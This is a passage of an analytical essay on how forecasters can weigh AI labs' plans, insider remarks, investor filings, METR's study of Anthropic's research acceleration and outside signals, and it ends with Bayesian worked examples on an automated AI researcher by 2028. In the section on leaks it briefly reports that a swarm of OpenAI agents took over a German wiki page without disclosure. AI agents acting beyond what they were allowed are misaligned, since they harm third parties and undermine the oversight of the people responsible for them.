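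The pace of releases isn't good evidence of faster research either. Faisal (2026) notes in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that the four Gemini 4 models (Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon) offer different trade-offs between speed and depth. A laboratory can release several versions of one advance in five weeks without making the next advance any sooner.

The two statements therefore probably don't conflict. AI's effect on Google's research may also have grown in the weeks between them. That is somewhat plausible, since METR's central estimate for Anthropic was roughly twice the earlier pace, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. But a forecaster trying to predict Gemini 5's release date would do better to wait for Google's next report than to rely on the interview.

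### Offhand remarks and official documents

Greenblatt concludes from the coding forecast that Amodei's off-the-cuff statements deserve little trust, even on simple questions of fact, and least of all when Amodei has something to gain. He does believe specific, precise and non-speculative claims in Anthropic's system cards, the technical documents it publishes with its models. He trusts them more because several people usually check such a document before it comes out, critics can return to its exact wording years later, and since January 2026 a false statement about catastrophic risk can break Californian law.

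The code figures support him. Anthropic's official figure was lower than its leaders' and came with a definition. According to a footnote, the leaders' "90% or more" includes scripts and experimental code, while the official figure covers only code merged for production use. The company also reports that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Official figures can still become less precise when others repeat them. The Decoder's headline about the same publication said Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code, although the article itself gave the 80% figure.

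Greenblatt's rule depends heavily on the words "not speculative", since reviewers can check a measurement against the data but not a guess about the future. In March 2025, Anthropic officially told the US government that it expected "powerful AI systems" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities matching or exceeding those of Nobel Prize winners in most fields. At the Council on Foreign Relations that same month, Amodei said that similar systems might take two, three or "maybe four years", and put his confidence at 70% or 80%. His spoken estimate was more useful to a forecaster because it had a wider range and a probability.

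The best counterexample I know of is a score Meta published when it launched its Llama 4 models in April 2025. Meta reported that the Maverick model had scored 1417 on LMArena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one, which put it second in the rankings. The score was official, precise and about the present, but as Meta said in the small print, it came from an "experimental chat version", not the model people could download. When LMArena tested the downloadable version, it came 32nd.

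In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who had recently left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results had been "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different versions of the model for different tests. He had reasons to criticise Meta, since he had fallen out with its new AI leadership and was starting a rival company, but LMArena's test had already confirmed his main point. This insider's remark was therefore more informative than the company's own figures.

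This counts against a broader rule that any precise official claim is safe to believe. Meta wrote its announcement to attract users, and a careful reader needed to check that Meta was releasing the version it had tested. The example doesn't refute Greenblatt, who was writing about Anthropic's system cards, not launch announcements.

The speaker's interests can matter as much as the setting. Amodei's most accurate comment on his coding forecast in October 2025 was an offhand remark to Benioff that the 90% figure did not apply uniformly. He gained nothing by saying so, and the remark was a better guide to Anthropic's code than the claim he had made a moment earlier.

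## Work that plans leave out and how outsiders detect it

Outsiders can question an insider only about work they know exists. Published plans leave out a great deal, sometimes including the model a forecaster would most like to know about, so forecasters need to know whether an omission is evidence of anything. Economists have a well-known argument that silence means bad news. That argument applies to some kinds of AI work, but not to the results a laboratory most wants to keep from its rivals.

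### When silence means bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately studied sellers who can prove what they say about a product at no cost. Milgrom (1981) concluded in *Good News and Bad News* that buyers will assume anything such a seller withholds is unfavourable. This leads to what economists call unravelling, in which the seller has to disclose mediocre and even bad news because buyers would otherwise suspect something worse (Harbaugh and To, 2005).

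Suppose three laboratories have unreleased models that score 90, 50 and 40 on a test outsiders trust. Outsiders know the three scores but not which laboratory has which, and each laboratory wants to look as strong as possible. If none of them publishes its score, outsiders expect the average, 60, from each. The laboratory with 90 therefore publishes its score. Outsiders now expect 45 from each of the others, so the laboratory with 50 publishes too. The last laboratory doesn't need to publish, because outsiders can work out that its score is 40.

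Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that this process can stop early if disclosure harms the organisation that discloses. For example, details of a new product inform a company's rivals as well as its shareholders (Darrough, 1993). Suppose publishing does each laboratory harm equivalent to losing 20 points. The strongest still publishes, since 90 minus 20 leaves it with 70, more than the 60 it would get by staying silent. The laboratory with 50 stays silent, because publishing would leave it with 30 and outsiders would never put it below 40. The weakest also stays silent, so outsiders can't tell the two apart.

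In AI, publishing the best results probably does a laboratory the most harm, because rivals gain most from copying those. If publishing would lose the strongest laboratory 60 points and the others none, the strongest keeps quiet. The other two could prove their scores without such a loss, but that would lower outsiders' opinion of them from 60 to 50 or 40, so they keep quiet too, protected by the strongest laboratory's secrecy.

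The original argument also assumes that the company knows the bad news. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its safety classifiers. Nobody could have learned anything about its intentions from its silence during those months.

A company's silence is most informative when it concerns something the company could easily prove and that wouldn't help a competitor. If a laboratory doesn't say whether anyone outside tested its new model, probably nobody did, or the tests went badly. Outsiders learn almost nothing from its silence about its next training method, because competitors could use that information. When a company marks its omissions, readers at least know that its plan is incomplete. Anthropic, for example, says it has redacted its public roadmap, partly to protect intellectual property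 and partly to avoid informing attackers.

### Three projects that no plan had announced

Google revealed in May 2016 that it had designed its own AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), and had been using it in its data centres for more than a year. Until then, anyone who estimated Google's computing power from the chips it bought would have missed the TPUs, which were already running some of its main products.

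News of OpenAI's reasoning models leaked before the company announced them. In November 2023 Reuters and The Information reported on a project called Q*, which could solve mathematical problems it had not seen before. Altman called the reports an "unfortunate leak" and would not discuss the project. Later press reports connected it with one codenamed Strawberry, which OpenAI released as o1 in September 2024. The company's own account came nearly ten months after the leak, and the work had begun some time before the leak.

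The 2026 case is "Model 2", a model more capable than Mythos 5 that Anthropic had built but kept for internal use. Mowshowitz discusses it in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic revealed the model in its own risk report, which was published in mid-August and assessed the models it had on 15 July, so it had probably kept the model secret for at least a month. The company's policy requires regular risk reports, but Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic disclosed a lot that it didn't have to. His opinion of the company improved moderately, on the assumption that it was not "silently omitting the worst of it".

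Satellite pictures and building permits would not have revealed any of the three secrets. An outsider who judged these companies by their products would have been at least a month behind in one case and more than a year behind in another. Measurements can stay private for even longer. OpenAI had tracked its researchers' experiments since January 2025, as Kahn notes, but published the trend only in September 2026.

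### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Outsiders can avoid much of this guesswork if a laboratory gives them access. METR studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to estimate how much AI was speeding up its research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

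The data included scores for unreleased models. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR did not ask to try those models itself. But it learned when each model had become available to most employees, so it could place the unreleased models on the same timeline as the rest.

METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025 the scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable assumptions, for example about how difficulty varies between tasks, gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suggests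 that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

Most of the team concluded from this and other evidence that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. METR said it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. AP (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, which leaves out the restriction to well-specified tasks. This restriction matters because researchers also have to decide which experiments are worth running, and no benchmark measures that skill well.

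METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration in Anthropic's progress. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the pace had doubled by then, it would have been about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help. But other causes probably mattered more in late 2025, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

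METR had to leave out most of its best evidence because Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public. METR had kept the right to say so and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material, so it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. Many outsiders would have wanted to know that split in particular after OpenAI's 20% pledge.

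Anthropic said it redacted the details because they could help other developers go faster. This is the same drawback of disclosure that stops unravelling, so the redactions aren't good evidence that the hidden material was embarrassing. Readers still have to trust METR, which disclosed two reasons for caution. One member of its team had discussed a job at Anthropic and declined an offer, and METR could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. Both are more likely to make METR too gentle than too harsh, so its criticisms of Anthropic are easier to believe.

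### How much faster are the researchers?

Anthropic's staff said in informal Slack polls that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Brinsa points out that the polls also don't measure how fast the research as a whole moves, because an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a training run.

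Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the two figures are compatible. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Cotra's calculation starts from the fact that a model's capability depends on both training compute and the quality of the algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, the algorithms have to improve about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Better algorithms in turn need both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally:

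speed of algorithmic progress = √(increase in labour × increase in experiment compute)

Making algorithmic progress two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much labour if experiment compute follows its earlier trend. Cotra raises this estimate to about ten times as much because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

The result is close to the staff's 12, but Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain, and it depends heavily on the assumption that labour and compute matter equally. If labour mattered less, researchers would need a larger speed-up. The calculation shows that the staff's claim of 12 times could be consistent with a doubling of overall progress, but people who misjudge their own productivity could have given the same answer.

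Thomas Kwa, also of METR, tried to infer the researchers' speed from Anthropic's eightfold increase in merged code. If work other than coding had taken half of their time and could not go faster, code output could at most have doubled. An eightfold rise would suggest that AI had sped up other work as well. One objection is that the extra code may only test more ideas without producing good ones more often. Some of Kwa's colleagues also disagree with his model.

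### What Anthropic told the public and its investors

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for when AI dramatically accelerates AI progress. It applies when the company observes or expects two years' worth of progress in a single year and automated AI research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of that. Anthropic's public statements about its position changed several times between August and November.

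| Date in 2026 | Source | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-August | Public risk report | Research is significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| 26 October | First share-offering filing | It might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment | It had failed to identify one in time in the past, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
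| 9 November | System card for Mythos 5.2 | This model does not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment | It has met the threshold |

Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) presented the August claim to investors as saying that research was not yet twice as fast. The private version of the report, which METR read, was much less definite. Brinsa reports that its central estimate of the speedup factor was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private report's numbers that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

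That is less than two, so the public statement was accurate. But readers could not tell 1.97 from 1.3, and METR thought the public version understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against that view. METR had been harsher about the previous risk report, from February. In May, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of how Anthropic had designed and interpreted a staff survey.

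In the November filing, Anthropic based its determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. The filing is therefore compatible with the previous day's system card, which concerned one model. METR's estimate doesn't settle the matter, because the policy compares current progress with the fastest sustained pace Anthropic achieved without much help from AI, while METR used the average from March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been a slow period. If the fastest earlier pace was 20% above that average, METR's 1.9 would be about 1.6 on the policy's measure. Cotra thinks the same evidence shows that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

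Outsiders can't check the determination, because the filing does not specify the future models, their expected acceleration or when Anthropic expects it. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Someone who followed Anthropic through its safety publications could easily have missed a statement it made to prospective investors.

Those readers had different interests from the readers of the risk report. A week later, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offered about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, worth $56 billion to $63 billion in total. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the company's core business plan as using AI to improve AI. Faster research was therefore attractive to investors as well as worrying for safety. The cautious wording in August and the firmer wording in November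 each suited its audience, but Anthropic also had three more months of evidence by November. Because Anthropic could be sued over the later statement, it is fairly good evidence of what the company believed, but weaker evidence that the acceleration will happen.

### Traces from outside

Very few outsiders get the access METR has. The rest have to look for signs in a company's ordinary business, and these tend to show that a project exists but not how well it is going.

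Job adverts have to describe the work well enough to attract the right people. OpenAI's robotics vacancies were a clue to its humanoid robot about a month before the press reported it, but gave no clue to the team's disbanding. A company may advertise jobs for work it is only exploring, or leave an advert online after changing its mind.

Staff moves can reveal a project before an organisation announces it. Richard Ho, who had helped lead the development of Google's TPUs, became OpenAI's head of hardware in late 2023, almost two years before OpenAI and the chipmaker Broadcom announced that they were making a chip together. A specialist's arrival is easier to interpret than a departure, since people leave for many reasons. SemiAnalysis treated departures from Google DeepMind as one sign that the laboratory was declining, shortly before it regained the lead.

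A company's research papers can contain clues that are obvious only later. In May 2023, 16 months before it released o1, OpenAI published a method for training models by checking each step of a mathematical solution. Many other papers from that year led to no product, so it would have been hard to pick out this one at the time.

A sudden stop in publication can also be a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. He was right, but the same inference is much weaker in AI because companies now routinely withhold results, and a missing paper may only mean that a company has changed its publication rules. OpenAI left the size and training method of GPT-4 out of its 2023 technical report. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was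 holding back some strategically important papers for six months.

Suppliers reveal AI organisations' plans because they have their own investors to inform. In September 2025 Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said that a new customer had ordered more than $10 billion of AI hardware. Press reports identified the customer as OpenAI. A Broadcom executive denied this in October, and in December Tan named Anthropic as the customer. Tan's first statement was good evidence of a very large order, but for a month or more many outsiders attributed the order to the wrong laboratory.

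Leaks can reveal more than any of these, including a project's name and what staff think of it. In March 2026, leaked material showed that Anthropic had a new tier of models called Capybara, larger and more capable than its Opus models. About two weeks later, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which appears to belong to that tier. Leaks also reveal incidents, such as one Kahn describes in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki page. Kahn reports that evidence of the takeover emerged in early September and that OpenAI had not disclosed it.

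The Q* leak shows that a report of real work can still mislead. Reuters linked the project to Altman's brief removal and to a letter in which researchers reportedly warned the board of a danger to humanity. Other reporters soon disputed that the board had received such a letter. The reasoning method was real and important, but readers who believed the whole story would have expected something far more dangerous than o1. Sources also choose what to leak, and they are more likely to leak alarming or flattering results than ordinary ones.

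Prediction markets can reveal information from people who would never talk to a reporter. On a site such as Polymarket, traders buy contracts that pay $1 if, for example, a company releases a model by a certain date, so a price of 30 cents implies roughly a 30% chance. Wired reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets. It also described an analysis of trading before OpenAI's October 2025 web browser launch, in which 13 new accounts bet about $300,000 on the right outcome within 40 hours. That pattern is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that the traders worked for OpenAI or knew someone who did.

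Suppose large bets from new accounts come before 60% of launches and, because traders follow rumours and copy each other, before 20% of dates with no launch. Such bets would have a likelihood ratio of 3 and would raise a 20% chance of a launch to about 43%. A forecaster who starts from the market price after the bets should not make this adjustment, because the price already reflects them. In a market with little money, one confident but ignorant trader can move the price a long way.

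Traders with good inside information can also lose. Insiders who knew how capable GPT-6.1 Astra was could have bet on an October release and lost, because the company's safety staff had not yet decided.

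## How to combine plans, assurances and outside evidence in a forecast

Forecasters with no inside information can ignore what laboratories say and extend measured trends instead. If the best model's score on a test has risen by 20 points a year, they predict another 20 points next year. This method takes little work, and no laboratory's publicity can bias it. It has also been accurate enough recently that a stated plan is worth using only if it improves on the trend's prediction.

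### How well outsiders predicted 2025

Around the start of 2025, AI Digest asked people to predict where AI would stand at the end of the year. Epoch AI later analysed the answers with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The 421 participants came mostly from AI Digest's newsletter on AI progress and its posts on X, so they were not a cross-section of experts. About three quarters said they had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

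| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench: professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
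| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

The forecasts of benchmark scores were good, except those for Cybench. Some participants who explained their Cybench forecasts relied on how hard the tasks seemed and ignored the existing trend. Others expected companies to avoid reporting high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. Companies did report high scores, so guessing at a company's incentives can also mislead a forecaster.

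OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and FrontierMath scores jumped from 2% to about 25%. The median FrontierMath forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards. People overreacted to the news, but their median forecast still became more accurate.

Participants who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three staff members of its publisher, the AI Futures Project, which is known for expecting fast progress, came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. All three did worst on a benchmark where they had overestimated progress.

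AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and OpenAI raised all three. Those forecasts average −1.03 bits on the logarithmic score, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time. Outsiders predicted test scores much better than they predicted OpenAI's ratings of its own models.

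The forecasts were furthest off on revenue. The starting figure of $4.7 billion was partly out of date, which explains only some of the error. Epoch AI puts the true figure at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. Many participants expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew 4.8 times in a year, so even tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, far below the result.

Experts can do worse than these enthusiasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

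### What a plan can add to a trend

OpenAI's own plan would have improved the revenue forecast. In September 2024 The New York Times reported that the company expected revenue of $11.6 billion in 2025. OpenAI was then on course to end 2024 at an annualised $5.5 billion, so to take in $11.6 billion in 2025 it would have to end that year at an annual rate of roughly $18 billion to $21 billion. That is more than the participants predicted for all three companies together, and OpenAI did end 2025 at about $20 billion. A company knows its orders and upcoming launches, which past revenue doesn't reflect.

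Plans add less to a forecast of capability, but trends in capability are also less definite than they look. The best-known trend is in METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. The horizon had reached at least 16 hours by spring 2026. By March 2028, it will reach about six working months if it doubles every four months, or about one working month if it doubles every seven months, the older rate.

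Forecasters who know the data well can still choose the wrong rate. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, a little above the long-run trend. Less than two months later, after METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra (2026) called that prediction much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR's estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

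METR's estimate of how quickly AI time horizons double is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would shift any predicted date by about five months if the doubling time is four months. A steady doubling may not mean steady progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

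A trend also doesn't show when a model will reach a milestone such as "automated researcher". In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say they don't know what time horizon would let a company do without human programmers, or whether any finite horizon would. They now prefer to extrapolate from measures of how much AI speeds up programmers, and most of those measures come from inside the companies.

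Forecasters can also use companies' internal figures to correct a trend. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with what OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's use of AI. For the same models, the extrapolated length of task that AI completes 80% of the time was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Part of the gap may arise because researchers give agents some tasks that nobody could complete. But the gap is too large for a forecaster to assume that an AI with a one-month benchmark horizon can do a month of real research.

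Forecasters can also use plans to anticipate interruptions. They could not have predicted from any trend line that OpenAI would pause some of its training in July 2026 or that Anthropic would move a pretraining run to January.

### The procedure

A forecaster who wants to use all this evidence can take it in the following order.

1. Fix the resolution criteria. If the company controls the measure, decide in advance what happens if it changes the measure. AI Digest had to abandon one question because OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of tracked risks in April 2025.
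2. Choose a prior, meaning the probability before any new evidence. Take it from trends and from the record of similar plans.
3. Multiply the odds by a likelihood ratio for each new piece of evidence. Evidence is new only if the prior doesn't already reflect it. The hard part is to imagine the target failing and ask how often the same statement would appear anyway.
4. Widen the range for the horizon. Even one year ahead, only 58% of the ranges for revenue contained the result, though participants had been 80% sure of them. If the middle of the range stays where it is, widening it moves the chance of meeting a deadline towards 50%.
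5. Name the observation that would change the estimate, and say by how much.

Few forecasters say in advance which observations would change their forecast. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) come close in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. When Kokotajlo moved his median date for automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028, they listed the reasons, including a switch from a doubling time of 5.5 months to one of four months. A reader can reject one of these reasons and keep the others. But they gave the list after changing their minds, and forecasters who name the observations beforehand find it harder to explain away an awkward result.

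### When two sources share one belief

A roadmap and an insider's assurance are rarely independent evidence. The insider has usually read the roadmap, may have helped write it, and hears the same internal briefings as its authors. Jakub Pachocki announced OpenAI's 2028 target in a livestream, has discussed it in interviews, and signed the company's June 2026 plan with Sam Altman. All three largely reflect Pachocki's opinion, so counting them as separate pieces of evidence would give it too much weight.

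Suppose 100 laboratories could reach some target and 20 will. Of those 20, 12 (60%) promise it in a roadmap, as do 16 of the other 80 (20%), so the likelihood ratio is 3. A roadmap promise therefore raises the chance of success from 20% to 12 in 28, or 43%. If an insider then says the target is on course, that assurance, taken alone, might also have a likelihood ratio of 3. Counting both in full multiplies the original odds by 9 and raises the chance to 69%.

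But the assurance comes from someone whose company has already published the roadmap, and such people tend to repeat it. If they do so in 90% of the cases where the target will be met and 75% of those where it won't, the ratio is only 1.2. The correct figure is then 47%, so counting both sources in full has added 22 percentage points of confidence that nobody has earned. The general rule is:

ratio for the second source = its probability if the target will be met, given the first source ÷ its probability if it won't, given the first source

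When those two probabilities are hard to guess, a rough alternative is to raise the second ratio to a power between 0 (pure repetition) and 1 (full independence). A power of one half turns a ratio of 3 into 1.7 and gives a chance of 57% in this example.

An insider's claim deserves more weight when it contradicts the roadmap, because loyalty and shared briefings don't explain the disagreement. Outside sources can also rely on the same evidence as each other. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts sharply in November 2026, and their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* names METR's study of Anthropic as the biggest single reason. Anyone who starts from their forecast and then adjusts for METR's study counts that study twice.

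### When the sources disagree

An engineer may say that a breakthrough is months away while the company's documents don't mention it. The omission is evidence against the claim only if one of those documents, such as a safety report, ought to discuss the capability. Either way, the remark is better evidence of what the company is working on than of when the work will succeed, and forecasters should base the expected level of capability on the trend.

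When an executive says that the company is slowing down but its spending keeps rising, a forecast for the next two or three years should give more weight to the spending, because the company has signed contracts and the chips will arrive. The executive may still be telling the truth, since the chips may be used to serve customers and the executive can delay a particular model.

When a company promises restraint against its own incentives, the most important factor is how far ahead the forecast looks. Anthropic maintained its promise to pause for 29 months, then dropped it, partly because its competitors were moving ahead. Over shorter periods, companies sometimes act against their incentives, as OpenAI did when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra although customers wanted it. A promise of restraint should therefore carry considerable weight in a forecast of the next release but little in a forecast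 three years ahead, unless someone outside the company can enforce it.

| What the forecaster wants to know | Source that should usually prevail | Why | What should override it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | The current plan, for a year or two | It describes work that already has staff and money | A new research head, or a better method elsewhere |
| Date | The announced date, corrected by past slips | Planners underestimate delays | A finished model, whose announced date needs little correction |
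| Level of capability | Measured trends and outside tests | Plans describe capability vaguely, and companies want to look advanced | Evaluators with access to internal results |
| Scale | Contracts, permits and satellite images | Someone is already paying | Trouble with finance or power supply |
| Restraint | Enforceable rules, then incentives | Companies can rewrite their own promises | A costly step the company has already taken |

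### An automated AI researcher by March 2028

OpenAI's target has changed since October 2025. The Decoder described it then as a fully autonomous researcher that could run its own projects, while The Information reported only "more advanced AI research". In June, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that by March 2028 OpenAI "may have a significant fraction of our research being done by AI systems", working alongside its own researchers. In September, OpenAI was again aiming for "an automated AI researcher", but one under human supervision. Fortune (2026) describes it as a system that could set its own research questions.

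These versions could easily produce different grades, so the forecast needs two questions. The first is whether OpenAI will announce by 31 March 2028 that it has an automated AI researcher, by its own definition. The second is whether its best system by then would pass an outside test. Evaluators would give the system ten questions from unpublished papers and no human help. It would pass if reviewers who didn't know who wrote its papers would accept at least five of them at a leading conference. This test is a larger and more strictly blinded version of the one by Kirgis and colleagues, which an agent failed twice in 2026.

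Companies' record on targets they grade themselves gives a prior for the first question. Five such targets have come due, OpenAI's research intern and four of Anthropic's roadmap goals, and on a lenient reading the companies met four. All five ran for less than a year, but this target runs for 29 months, so a starting probability of two in three seems more sensible than four in five.

For the second question, the prior has to come from trends. Lifland and colleagues forecast when a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without its AI ones. Their methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, assuming no deliberate slowdown. This milestone is harder to reach than ten papers, which supports a high prior.

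There are also reasons for a lower prior, so 50% is a compromise. The group's record is mixed. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the group's earlier scenario, a figure later revised to about 75%. In August 2026, however, even the group's most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance to the acceleration the group now infers from METR's study. When a result is that surprising, either the model or the measurement may be wrong. METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. The evidence also concerns Anthropic, not OpenAI.

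Two results appeared after that forecast. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), the measurements included tasks that need judgment, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Two days earlier, OpenAI had published new figures on its own agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and failed 75% of complex coding tasks of one kind. Both results point to the same weakness outside tidy problems, so the second should count for less. Alone it might deserve a ratio of 0.7, which becomes 0.84 when raised to the power of one half.

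Every input in the next table is illustrative.

| Input | OpenAI declares success | Outside test would agree |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 67% (odds of 2 to 1) | 50% (odds of 1 to 1) |
| Softer wording in June 2026 | × 1.5 | × 0.9 |
| OpenAI reports "strong progress" in September | × 1.1 | × 1 |
| METR's judgment tasks | × 1 | × 0.6 |
| OpenAI's November figures, discounted | × 1 | × 0.84 |
| Chance without a long slowdown | 77% | 31% |
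| Chance with a long slowdown | 40% | 10% |
| Final chance, if a long slowdown has a 25% chance | 68% | 26% |

The softer wording makes it easier for OpenAI to declare success, but it also suggests that the company is less sure of building a fully autonomous researcher. The claim of "strong progress" is weak evidence, because OpenAI would probably have said so in any case. The slowdown needs its own rows because the trend forecasts assume there won't be one, while OpenAI says it will slow or stop work that it can't make safe. The 40% allows for OpenAI declaring success on a modest definition even if there is a slowdown.

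If OpenAI would declare success whenever it had a system good enough to pass the test, a declaration would raise the chance of a pass only from 26% to 38% (a likelihood ratio of about 1.8). An outsider who hears the declaration in March 2028 should still think the system would probably fail.

The prior for the outside test is the most doubtful input. Starting at 25% instead of 50% lowers the final chance of a pass to 12%, and starting at 75% raises it to 46%. Doubling the chance of a slowdown to 50% has less effect, lowering the chance of a pass to 21% and of a declaration to 58%.

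A repeat of the Kirgis experiment in 2027 would be a good observation to name in advance. If blind reviewers accepted one of two papers, the forecaster might triple the odds, which would raise the probability from 26% to about 51%. After two more rejections, the forecaster might divide the odds by three, which would lower it to about 10%. Another sign to watch is the share of high-level planning in OpenAI's agent logs. In August 2026, planning was still a minimal fraction of what the agents produced, and people set the research priorities. A system that chooses its own questions should change that well before the deadline.

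### The objection that the ratios are invented

The ratios in the table are guesses, because nobody has a list of a hundred companies that softened a target from which to measure how often the softening came before success. Another forecaster could reasonably use 0.8 where the table has 0.6. The inputs support only "about one in four", so writing the result as 26% makes it look too exact. Forecasters can also be tempted to adjust the ratios until they give the answer they already had in mind.

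A forecaster who reads the same evidence and says "probably not" has also weighed it, but hasn't shown how. If forecasters write down their inputs, two who disagree can see whether they differ about the trend, METR's results or what would count as an automated researcher. The arithmetic also shows how much evidence an extreme claim needs. To go from 26% to 90%, a forecaster needs further evidence that is about 26 times more likely if the system will pass than if it won't. An executive's confidence in an interview is much weaker evidence than that.

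Forecasters who write down their ratios can also improve them. After recording 50, a forecaster can compare the forecasts with what happened and find, for instance, that the ratio for assurances should have been 1.1 instead of 2. The participants in the AI Digest survey can now make that kind of correction to their revenue forecasts, because they gave numbers before they knew the answer.
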